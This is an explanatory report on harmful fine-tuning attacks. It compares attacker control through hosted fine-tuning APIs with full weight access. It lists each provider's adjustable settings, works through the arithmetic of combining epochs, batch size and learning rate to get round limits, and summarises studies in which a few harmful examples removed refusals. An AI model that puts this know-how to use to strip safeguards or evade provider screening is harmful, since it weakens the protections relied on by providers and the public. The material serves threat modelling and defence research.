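# Attacker capabilities under hosted fine-tuning APIs compared with full weight access

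## Fine-tuning, safeguards and the levels of access

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model. Companies use it to fit a general model to a particular job, such as sorting support tickets or drafting contracts. It can also remove a model's safeguards, which are the refusal behaviour its developer trained into it and any filters its provider runs around it. Harmful fine-tuning removes them deliberately, so that the model complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. Some attackers do this through a company that keeps the model on its own servers and trains it on customers' data. Others obtain a copy of the model and train it themselves. An attacker with a copy has far more control, but it is not obvious how much of that extra control an attack needs.

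### Weights and the update rule

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. It writes an answer by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text according to those probabilities. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the probabilities. A large open model can have 975 billion of them, according to *Inkling* (2026), the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab's announcement of its first model. Both the model's skills and its tendency to refuse some requests depend on the weights, so anyone who can change the weights can change either.

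Training changes the weights in many small corrections. The trainer shows the model an example, say a question with its answer, and measures how badly the model predicts the answer. This measure is the loss. It is high when the model gives the example answer a low probability. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Moving every weight a little way against its entry therefore lowers the loss. One step of training is:

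new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

In symbols, w′ = w − α∇L(w), where w is the old weights, w′ is the new weights, α is the step size, or learning rate, and ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss L at the old weights. Practical training software refines this rule but still uses the old weights, the gradient and a step size. For instance, the widely used Adam optimiser adapts the step for each weight to that weight's recent gradients.

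An attacker may control all of these quantities or almost none. The old weights w determine which model the attack starts from, and the attacker may or may not be able to read them. The loss L depends on both the examples and the rule that scores the model. Reinforcement fine-tuning, for example, scores the model's own answers instead of training it on example answers. α sets the size of the step. The formula leaves out how many times the step repeats, usually counted in epochs (complete passes through the data). It also leaves out which weights may change. A common resource-saving method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), for example, freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. Somebody also has to store and run the finished model, w′.

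### How safeguards get into a model, and how training removes them

A model trained only on internet text has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers add one in a later stage called safety alignment. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes the usual methods. Developers train the model to imitate safe answers to harmful questions, or they train it on human preferences between better and worse answers. Both methods change the same weights as the first training, using the same update rule. Filters are separate programs that check prompts and answers while the model runs, so training the model doesn't change them.

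Alignment also leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is hard to remove knowledge from a model. So an attacker does not usually have to teach the model anything about the harmful subject. The attacker only has to make compliance more probable than refusal, and a loss computed on compliant answers pushes the model in that direction.

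Huang and colleagues traced this in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that they aligned themselves. They fine-tuned copies of it on a sentiment-classification task, mixing in a growing share of harmful questions with compliant answers. As the share rose, the model gave more harmful answers and its loss on the original alignment data increased, which they interpreted as forgetting. Accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed, so a customer or provider who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In runs on harmful data alone, the loss also fell on harmful examples outside the training data, so the model was learning a general willingness to comply and not just memorising answers.

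Harmless data can have a similar effect, though the evidence is less uniform. Huang and colleagues found that training on sentiment data or school mathematics alone barely raised the harmful score. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of the opposite, including cases where mathematics problems broke a model's guardrails. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that purely benign samples could compromise instruction-tuned models, but that the strength of attacks in general depended heavily on the model. Harmful data look more dependable for an attacker than benign data, which work on some models and tasks but not others.

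It is puzzling that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour at all. Springer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that deleting a particular set of about 3% of a model's weights makes its safety behaviour collapse. Safety seems to depend on a small part of the space of possible weight changes, which an unrelated change should miss. They estimate that if fine-tuning shifts the weights by a small amount Δw, the loss of aligned behaviour is roughly ½ ΔwᵀFΔw, where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a shift in each direction. A few directions have very large values in F and most have values near zero. For a shift in a random direction, the expected damage shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of weights, so it is close to zero for a model with billions of weights.

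However, fine-tuning does not move the weights in random directions. Springer and colleagues prove that if the loss surface of the new task curves in a certain way relative to the sensitive directions, training drifts into them even when its first step avoids them. The drift grows at least with the square of training time t. Damage grows with the square of the drift, so early on it grows at least as t⁴, and doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by sixteen. The result holds only near the starting weights, and its main version assumes a base model that fits its alignment data perfectly, which they call idealised. It explains how a model can seem unaffected for a while and then fail quickly, but it does not show that every benign task meets the conditions.

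*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers another explanation, arguing that alignment trains a model both to recognise harmful requests and to refuse them, and that fine-tuning disrupts the narrow pathway connecting the two. Refusal collapses quickly, but the collapse is reversible. This fits the idea that refusal is a thin layer over abilities that remain intact, which would benefit an attacker who wants to use them.

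### What counts as a successful attack

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general abilities. A model that no longer refuses but has lost its coherence is useless for most purposes, including harmful ones.

The usual measure of the first half is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which the altered model complies. Researchers also call it a harmfulness score or harmful score, and they judge answers in different ways. Some use a moderation model that flags harmful text, some have GPT-4 rate the answer on a five-point scale, and some search the answer for set phrases. A phrase search that counts any answer without an apology as compliance would also count gibberish. Because the methods differ, figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

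Hence the need for a capability score alongside. Zloczower and colleagues attacked models carrying various defences against harmful fine-tuning. They rated answers from 0 to 1 by their usefulness for the harmful request, and tested general ability with 600 questions from four standard benchmarks. Three of their runs, all at the same training intensity, came out very differently:

| Model and defence | Harmfulness before → after | Capability before → after |
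| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat with Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| Zephyr-7B-β with CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| Qwen3-8B with VAA | peak 0.363, end 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |

On Llama-2, the attack produced a model that was more harmful and also scored higher on the multiple-choice capability test. On Zephyr, the attack reduced capability somewhat. The Qwen3 model ended up scoring close to chance on the four-option questions, so its increased harmfulness is of little use to an attacker. Judged on harmfulness alone, all three attacks would have counted as successes of different sizes. The capability test is also rough, as Zloczower and colleagues say, and a model can answer multiple-choice questions well without being able to carry out a long task. The "fine-tune accuracy" that many defence papers report is an even poorer measure of capability, because it covers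 only the task in the customer's data.

### Three levels of access

Who holds the weights, who runs the training and who runs the finished model can vary separately. Three combinations cover most of the ground.

| Access | Holds the weights | Runs the training | Runs the finished model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted fine-tuning API, closed-weight model | Provider | Provider, on the customer's data | Provider |
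| Low-level training API, open-weight model | Provider and anyone who downloads the base model | Provider's machines, under the customer's code | Provider, or the customer after a download |
| Full weight access | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |

A closed-weight model's parameters stay with its developer. With a hosted fine-tuning API, the customer uploads data, the provider trains a private version of the model, and the customer sends it prompts over the internet. The customer never sees the weights or gradients. Services differ in which training settings customers can adjust, but the provider can always inspect the data, filter the finished model's answers or close the account. It can also decide which weights training can change. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests a defence that freezes part of the model during fine-tuning. Because an attacker with a public copy could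 unfreeze the weights, the paper assumes for this test alone that a provider controls the training.

With a low-level training API, the customer writes the training procedure and the provider runs the computation. The best-known example is Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, whose customers supply "your code, loss, and rewards" (Thinking Machines Lab, *One Year of Tinker*, 2026). Tinker splits the update rule into separate calls, including one that computes gradients and another that updates the parameters with Adam (Thinking Machines Lab, *API Reference*). Fireworks AI offers a similar service, in which the customer's own function computes the loss from the probabilities the model gave each token. Tinker trains only LoRA matrices, not the full set of weights, and customers can download the result and use it elsewhere, where Thinking Machines Lab does not see the prompts.

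Most models on such a service are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The customer gains hardware, which is a substantial benefit for a model of Inkling's size. Providers usually pair a low-level API with open weights, but no technical rule requires it. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) that in November 2026 the company made a newer model, Inkling 2 Small, trainable on Tinker a week before the planned release of its weights. During that week, customers could write the training loop for a model they could not download.

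Full weight access means having a complete copy of the parameters, with freedom to read, change and run them. The copy usually comes from a public release, but a thief who took a closed model's weights would have the same access. The attacker can then choose every quantity in the update rule and controls everything that happens afterwards. Casper and colleagues stress that users can easily switch off any filters shipped with an open model, that nobody can monitor its use centrally, and that a release is irreversible. They contrast two OpenAI models. When testers found that an April 2025 update of the closed GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download over three million times a month.

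### The standard threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants and can do, and what the defender can do in return. The standard threat model for harmful fine-tuning comes from a 2024 survey by Huang and colleagues. In it, a user uploads a dataset in which a share p of the examples are harmful and the rest are ordinary. The user controls the data but not the training process or its hyperparameters (settings such as step size and number of epochs). The provider controls both, may filter or alter the data, and has its own harmful and safe examples for building defences. A defence should keep the fine-tuned model's harmfulness low without degrading its performance on the user's task.

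This threat model counts users who upload harmful data by accident as attackers, and even allows p = 0, so it covers more than deliberate harmful fine-tuning. Its deliberate attacker also has an unusual motive, which is to frame the provider by getting harmful answers from the provider's own servers and leaving it legally liable. An attacker who only wanted the harmful answers would be just as happy with a private copy that nobody could trace.

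The choice of motive helps explain why the survey concentrates on hosted services. In an early version, Huang and colleagues asked why anyone would attack a model they run themselves, and why its publisher should worry when the publisher bears no clear responsibility for the output. They also thought such a model would be very hard to defend, because a user with full control can always train it more aggressively. In their comparison of scenarios, the publisher of an open model can act only during the alignment stage, before release.

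*Antibody* (2026) and *Surgery* (2026) still address the hosted setting, proposing defences for a provider who receives a mixed dataset and runs the training itself. Li and colleagues distinguish four types of attacker: those who slip bad examples into training data, those who can read and edit weights, those who publish tampered add-ons for other people's models, and those who can only upload data to a service and watch the output. None of these quite describes a Tinker customer, who writes the loss function without needing a copy of the base model.

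A threat model lists what an attacker can do, but not which of those powers an attack needs. Casper and colleagues cite a string of studies to show how well tampering works on open-weight models, but add in a footnote that several of those studies used fine-tuning APIs. The attackers in those studies got past the safeguards without having the weights. We therefore need to find out whether removing the attacker's control over each part of the process stops the attack or only makes it slower and more expensive. These parts are the data, the step size, the number of epochs, the choice of weights to update, the reward signal and the finished model.

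## What hosted fine-tuning services let a customer set

OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Thinking Machines Lab all sell fine-tuning as a service. The first four mainly tune closed-weight models through a job form. The customer uploads a file of examples, fills in a few fields and gets back the name of a finished model. Amazon Bedrock tunes Anthropic's Claude models among others, and Microsoft Foundry tunes OpenAI's GPT models. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker is a low-level training API, which customers call from their own code instead of filling in a form.

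The table gives the position in early December 2026. Some of the published limits belong to older models, which the table names.

| | OpenAI | Google | Amazon Bedrock (Claude) | Microsoft (GPT models) | Tinker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest tunable model | GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini, existing customers only | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku; Haiku 4.5 unconfirmed | GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini; GPT-5 in private preview | Inkling 2 Small |
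| Training methods | Supervised, preference; reinforcement until October 2026 | Supervised, preference | Supervised | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | Any loss computed from the model's token probabilities |
| Dataset limits | At least 10 examples, up to 65,536 tokens each | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 10 million text examples, 1 GB file | Claude 3 Haiku: 32 to 10,000 examples | At least 10 examples | No uploaded file; customer's code sends each batch |
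| Epochs | Number or automatic | Number or automatic | 1 to 10 | Number or automatic | Customer's code decides |
| Batch size | Number or automatic | No setting | 4 to 256 | Number or automatic | Customer's code decides |
| Learning rate | Multiplier | Multiplier, default 1 | Multiplier, 0.1 to 2 | Multiplier | Actual rate, at every step |
| Adapter size | No setting | 1 to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1 to 8 for 2.5 Pro | No setting | No setting | Customer chooses |
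| Weights downloadable | No | No | No | No | Yes, the adapter |

### The models on offer

No closed-weight service lets customers tune its best model. Google comes closest. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on November 20, 2026. Google had released three Gemini 4 models (Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) earlier that month but did not list tuning among their features. Its sample code still used Gemini 3.5 Flash in July, so Google does update the tunable model, but that model trails the newest generation.

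The models OpenAI offers for fine-tuning are much further behind its newest ones. Its *Model optimization* guide lists the GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o and the small reasoning model o4-mini for its training methods, but no GPT-5 or GPT-6 model. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025.

For Amazon, the table gives the ranges it published for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. An Anthropic cookbook (a collection of sample code) lists the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 as a Bedrock base model. Sample code is weaker evidence than Amazon's list of supported models, which determines the jobs Bedrock accepts, so support for Haiku 4.5 is best treated as unconfirmed.

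The choice of models offered for fine-tuning limits what an attacker can get from a hosted service. Someone who strips the safeguards from GPT-4.1 mini ends up with roughly the abilities of GPT-4.1 mini, even if OpenAI's current models can do more.

### The training data

Customers have more control over the training data than over any other part of fine-tuning. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples but advises starting with 50 good ones, having seen improvements with 50 to 100. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, each example for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models can contain up to 65,536 tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one), and the service cuts off anything beyond that. Reinforcement fine-tuning had separate caps of 50,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

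Google Cloud let customers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Flash on up to 10 million text-only examples, or 300,000 that included images or other media, with up to 131,072 tokens in each. It also limited the training file to 1 GB, and most customers would reach that limit first. Ten million examples fit into 1 GB only if they average about 100 bytes, which is barely a sentence with formatting. At 1,000 bytes each, the file would hold a million. These figures date from December 2025, before Gemini 3.5 and 3.8 Flash, and may not apply to the newer models.

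Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, but only as advice for getting good results. None of these limits would stop an attacker with a small dataset. Providers can control the data mainly because they can read it. OpenAI, for example, automatically screened reinforcement fine-tuning files when a job started.

### Epochs, batch size and step size

Once the data are fixed, three settings determine how much training the model gets: the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning-rate multiplier. The batch size is the number of examples the service processes before it changes the weights once. Together with the epochs, it gives the number of updates:

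updates = epochs × examples ÷ batch size

The learning-rate multiplier then scales each update. If the provider's step size is α₀ and the customer's multiplier is m, the update rule becomes w′ = w − mα₀∇L(w). The customer picks m but usually does not know α₀. Setting m to 2 doubles the provider's step size, but the resulting step size may be very different at OpenAI and Google.

Even within narrow ranges, a customer who cannot change the training code can make one run hundreds of times longer than another. Under Amazon's limits for Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock, for example, 1,024 examples give 4 updates with one epoch and batches of 256, or 2,560 updates with ten epochs and batches of 4. The customer can also set the step size anywhere from 0.1 to 2 times Amazon's default. More updates do not always do proportionally more damage to safeguards, however.

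OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* reference lists a field for each of the three settings. Each field takes a number or "auto", and OpenAI recommends leaving them alone on a first run so that it can choose values to suit the size of the dataset. In its guide's example, the customer supplies only a model and a file, and the finished job's settings are ten epochs, a batch size of 1 and a multiplier of 1. With the minimum of ten examples, those values would mean 100 updates.

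Google offers fewer settings. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes fields for epochs, the learning-rate multiplier and adapter size, but none for batch size. A customer therefore cannot calculate the exact number of updates in advance, though doubling the epochs still doubles that number. Google charges by the number of dataset tokens multiplied by the number of epochs, so a longer run costs proportionally more.

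Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* endpoint takes the same kind of request as OpenAI's, with the same web path and field names, so code written for one service should need few changes to run on the other.

A cap on epochs limits each job but may not limit the total across jobs. At OpenAI, a customer can start a new job from a model they have already fine-tuned. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* describes a similar feature, which also lets a new job start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Where a provider allows this, two ten-epoch jobs on the same data train the model on it twenty times.

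Checkpoints also let a customer compare different amounts of training without paying for separate jobs. OpenAI saves a checkpoint after every epoch and keeps the last three, along with their loss and accuracy on any test data the customer supplied. The customer can also send prompts to each checkpoint, but never sees gradients. Trying many settings is slower. Google's default quota guarantees a project only one tuning job at a time, and a customer has to ask for more.

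### The loss and the weights that training may change

The job forms let a customer choose between methods of training, each with its own loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. The standard loss is

L = −Σ mᵢ log p(tokenᵢ)

where p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the i-th token of the example, and mᵢ is 1 if that token counts towards the loss and 0 if it does not. OpenAI gives the customer a small amount of control over mᵢ. In a conversation with several answers, the customer can mark individual answers to be ignored, so the model reads them as context but does not learn to imitate them.

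Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. OpenAI's version is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. In its standard form, the loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(β[(log p(A) − log p₀(A)) − (log p(B) − log p₀(B))])

Here A is the preferred answer, B is the other, p₀ is the probability under the starting model, p is the probability under the model in training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training raises the probability of A relative to B. OpenAI lets the customer set β and says that a higher value penalizes moving away from the starting model more heavily. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a method that uses the same kind of data.

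In reinforcement fine-tuning, the service generates several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The customer supplies the grader and can also adjust how much computation goes into exploring different answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide warns that the method doesn't work if the model never succeeds at the task, because there are no good answers to reinforce.

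In each of these choices, the customer picks from formulas the provider has already written. OpenAI's form has no field for a different loss or for the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. A customer can supply a random seed to make a run more repeatable, but cannot add a term to the loss or change the step size during the run.

The forms give customers just as little control over which weights change. Google tunes Gemini with adapters, which Google Cloud describes as updating a relatively small subset of the parameters. The customer can choose the adapter size, which affects how many parameters training can adjust. The options were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only went up to 8 for the larger 2.5 Pro. Microsoft says in its documentation that it uses LoRA, but customers cannot choose the size. OpenAI's form doesn't mention adapters.

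Google lets customers train every weight of some open models. For example, Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists both full fine-tuning and the adapter method for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. This gives an attacker little extra access, because anyone can download that model and train all of it elsewhere. Google provides only adapters for Gemini, whose weights are closed.

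### The winding down of OpenAI's service

OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024. On May 7, 2026 it told developers that it was closing the self-serve platform in stages. OpenAI gives the following timetable:

- From May 7, 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning could not create jobs.
- From July 2, 2026, neither could organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
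- From January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to create new jobs through the self-serve platform.

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down the base model underneath.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting had become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. As a result, it wrote, "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

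OpenAI has already shut down several tunable models. An August 2026 version of its *Deprecations* page listed October 23 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002. By November 18, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any of them. o4-mini was the only model OpenAI offered for reinforcement fine-tuning, so its shutdown ended that method on the self-serve platform two and a half months before the platform was due to close. The shutdowns also prevent researchers from repeating experiments on a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 through OpenAI's standard API.

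That leaves GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, all of which OpenAI plans to shut down on January 14, 2027. A customer whose last job finishes on January 6 can use the resulting model for eight days. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, so a few models may last longer.

Despite OpenAI's withdrawal, customers can still fine-tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which sets its own schedule. Microsoft planned to accept training jobs for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September 2026, and to keep the resulting models running until March 31, 2027. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, training continues until Microsoft retires the base model, and customers can use their tuned versions for another year. Microsoft has also offered reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, but only in a private preview.

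The provider decides how long a fine-tuned model stays available, so an attacker who tuned one through the API loses it when the provider retires it. The provider cannot retire a copy of the weights that the attacker has downloaded.

### Tinker's training loop

A Tinker customer's program runs on the customer's own computer, and a simple run goes like this:

1. The program chooses a base model and the size of the LoRA adapter.
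2. It sends a batch of examples and names a loss. Tinker runs the model on the batch and computes the gradients.
3. It asks for an optimiser step and supplies the learning rate. Tinker uses the Adam optimiser to update the adapter.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 as often as it likes, and can ask the partly trained model to answer prompts in between.
5. It saves the adapter, which the customer can then use on Tinker or download.

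Tinker does away with most of the settings in the job forms. It needs no epoch field, because an epoch is a loop in the customer's program. The program can show some examples once and others fifty times, or change the batch size during training. The customer sets the learning rate as an actual number and can change it at every step, whereas OpenAI and Google use one learning-rate multiplier for the whole job.

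The loss is the larger difference. Tinker has ready-made losses for supervised and reinforcement training, and lets customers write their own. A customer's function receives the log-probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in a batch, and returns a number for training to reduce. Both formulas above fit this pattern, so a customer could write either, combine them, or add a term that neither includes. For reinforcement training, the customer's program can generate answers, score them by any method and send back the results. The scoring happens on the customer's computer, so the provider need not see how it works.

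This is still less than full weight access. The customer's function receives the model's output probabilities but not its activations, the intermediate values the model computes, so the customer cannot use a loss that depends on them. The customer also cannot change the base weights, because Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, and cannot delete part of the model or edit a chosen weight by hand.

Downloading an adapter removes the provider's remaining control over the fine-tuned model only if the base model's weights are public, because the adapter doesn't work without them. If they are public, the customer can download them, add the adapter and run the model privately. In the week before the planned release of Inkling 2 Small's weights, a customer who downloaded an adapter for it could have used the adapter only on the provider's service.

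## How much training it takes: examples, epochs and learning rate

Dataset size, epochs, batch size and learning rate together set the amount of training, meaning how many times the service changes the weights and how large each change can be. A customer who can't raise one setting can often get the same result by raising another, which could undermine a provider's attempt to protect safeguards by fixing some of the settings. This also helps explain why studies that varied one setting at a time have disagreed.

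### Counting the steps

Each training step updates the weights once, using one batch of examples, so a job takes epochs × examples ÷ batch size steps. If the batch size is larger than the dataset, all the examples fit in one batch and each epoch is a single step.

The AWS reference page *Custom model hyperparameters* limits fine-tuning of Claude 3 models on Bedrock to at most 10 epochs, with batch sizes from 4 to 256. For a file of 100 examples, one epoch at batch size 256 gives 1 training step, while ten epochs at batch size 4 give 10 × 100 ÷ 4 = 250 steps.

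The learning-rate multiplier, which runs from 0.1 to 2, widens the range further. The gentlest job amounts to a tenth of one step at Amazon's default rate, and the most intense amounts to 500 such steps. The same 100 examples can therefore produce amounts of training that differ by a factor of 5,000. (Amazon defines the epoch count as a maximum, and a job can end early if the loss on validation data stops improving, so 250 steps is an upper limit.)

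### How far the weights can move

Multiplying the step size by the number of steps makes sense because of how Adam, the usual optimiser, works. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It then changes the weight by

Δw = −α × m ÷ (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and roughly the same size. Then m and √v are about equal in size, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, and the weight moves by about α, however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m averages out towards zero while v does not, and the weight moves less. After T steps, then, a weight has moved by roughly α × T at most. With a learning rate of 0.00001, for instance, 250 steps can move a weight by about 0.0025.

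The bound is rough because a step can exceed α by a small factor when a weight with tiny gradients suddenly gets a large one, and because many versions of Adam also shrink the weights slightly at every step. If the learning rate changes during the run, the sum of the rates replaces α × T. Plain gradient descent has no such bound, because its steps grow with the gradient.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to restore hazardous biology knowledge that other researchers' methods had suppressed. The table shows the training steps they report for two of those methods: ELM, which erases knowledge, and TAR, which aims to make the suppression survive retraining. Learning rates are multiples of the lowest one they tried.

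| Learning rate | ELM: steps | ELM: rate × steps | TAR: steps | TAR: rate × steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 510, almost no recovery | 510 |
| 5 | 33 | 165 | 126 | 630 |
| 8 | 30 | 240 | 76 | 608 |
| 10 | 23 | 230 | 66 | 660 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 66 | 1,980 |

For TAR, the product of learning rate and step count is nearly constant at the three middle rates, and the run at the lowest rate ended just short of that value with almost nothing recovered. We would expect this if the weights had to move a certain distance. The relation fails at the highest rate, where tripling the rate saved no steps. ELM fits less well because its product rises gradually from the start. The step counts are averages over a few runs, some of which vary widely, and relearning facts is a different task from unlearning refusal. Still, at low learning rates, an attacker can mostly compensate for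 a smaller rate by taking more steps.

### Ten examples and five steps

The best-known evidence on how little training an attack needs comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on small sets of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service, which at the time let customers change only one training setting, the number of epochs. They trained the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat themselves, updating every weight. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful.

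| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. On Llama-2, the runs with 10, 50 and 100 examples took 5, 25 and 50 steps, so the rise from 50% to 80% between 10 and 50 examples could come from the greater variety of examples or from longer training. Going from 50 to 100 examples produced no further increase.

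Qi and colleagues also varied the number of epochs while keeping the data fixed. It made little difference with 100 harmful examples, but much more with ten examples that were not explicitly harmful. With those ten, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama-2's rate was already 54.2% after three epochs, then levelled off at around 70%. Extra epochs seem to increase harmfulness until the safeguards are mostly gone, and have little effect after that.

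Their tests of learning rate and batch size used Alpaca, a harmless dataset of about 50,000 instructions and answers. One epoch at the officially recommended settings, about 390 steps, raised Llama-2's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1%. That run took nearly 80 times as many steps as the attack on the same model, though somewhat smaller ones, and did about a third of the damage. The content of the data therefore matters far more than the length of training. In the Alpaca tests, a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. More epochs did not always do so, probably because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

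The policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that removing safeguards was just as easy and affordable for closed models as for open ones. That was a fair reading of the 2023 results, but providers have since improved their data screening. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that the 2023 attacks no longer worked against it. Their own attacks did work, but a fine-tuning job on a closed-weight model cost them $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. The results of Qi and colleagues are still good evidence of how few steps an attack needs, but poor evidence of how easily an attacker could get the same file accepted today.

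### How settings change accidental safety loss

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that when harmless data weakens a model's safeguards, poor training settings cause much of the loss that others had blamed on fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of 14,400 harmless instructions and answers, while varying the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. They also varied gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before changing the weights and so works much like a larger batch. When a setting slowed learning, they trained for more epochs so that a model wouldn't look safe only because it had learned less.

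The fine-tuned model complied with 15.96% of harmful requests under ordinary settings and 4.62% under the best settings found, as judged by a search for refusal phrases. Its score for following ordinary instructions rose slightly with the best settings, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, compliance fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the instruction score also fell slightly.

Kim and colleagues then tested three models trained on Dolly with a wider range of prompts. The table compares ordinary settings with the best settings they found.

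| Model | Plain harmful requests: harmful answers | Jailbreak prompts: harmful answers | Harmless prompts: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.96% → 4.62% | 57.50% → 48.85% | 80.48 → 74.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.46% → 13.27% | 83.10% → 66.70% | 88.57 → 80.00 |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.04% → 18.27% | 79.95% → 65.65% | 82.86 → 77.62 |

Better settings helped a lot with plain requests and much less with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round refusals. The headline fall from 16% to 5% is real, but it was measured on plain requests, the easier test, and the better settings also lowered every model's score on harmless prompts by 5 to 9 points.

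They attribute this to how far the weights moved. Across their runs, compliance with harmful requests tended to rise with the distance between the fine-tuned weights and the original ones. They also added random noise to the original model's weights without training it. At a standard deviation of 0.004, its safe behaviour had disappeared while its usefulness was declining only slowly. This is compatible with the finding by Springer and colleagues that a shift in a random direction does almost no damage, because their result concerns a shift of fixed total length. Noise on every weight adds up to a very long shift in a model with billions of weights.

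However, the distance the weights move is not enough to predict the damage across different datasets. The five-step attack on Llama-2 could not have moved any weight by more than a few ten-thousandths, less than a tenth of that noise level. It did so much damage because the harmful examples pushed the weights in a damaging direction. Harmless datasets also differ in their effects. When Kim and colleagues trained on 50,000 examples from the ORCA dataset, compliance was only 0.19%. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, rated the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1 to 5 after training it on all or part of Dolly. The score was 1.21 with 100 random examples, 1.61 with the full dataset, and 3.71 with 100 examples selected for their unusually strong influence on the model.

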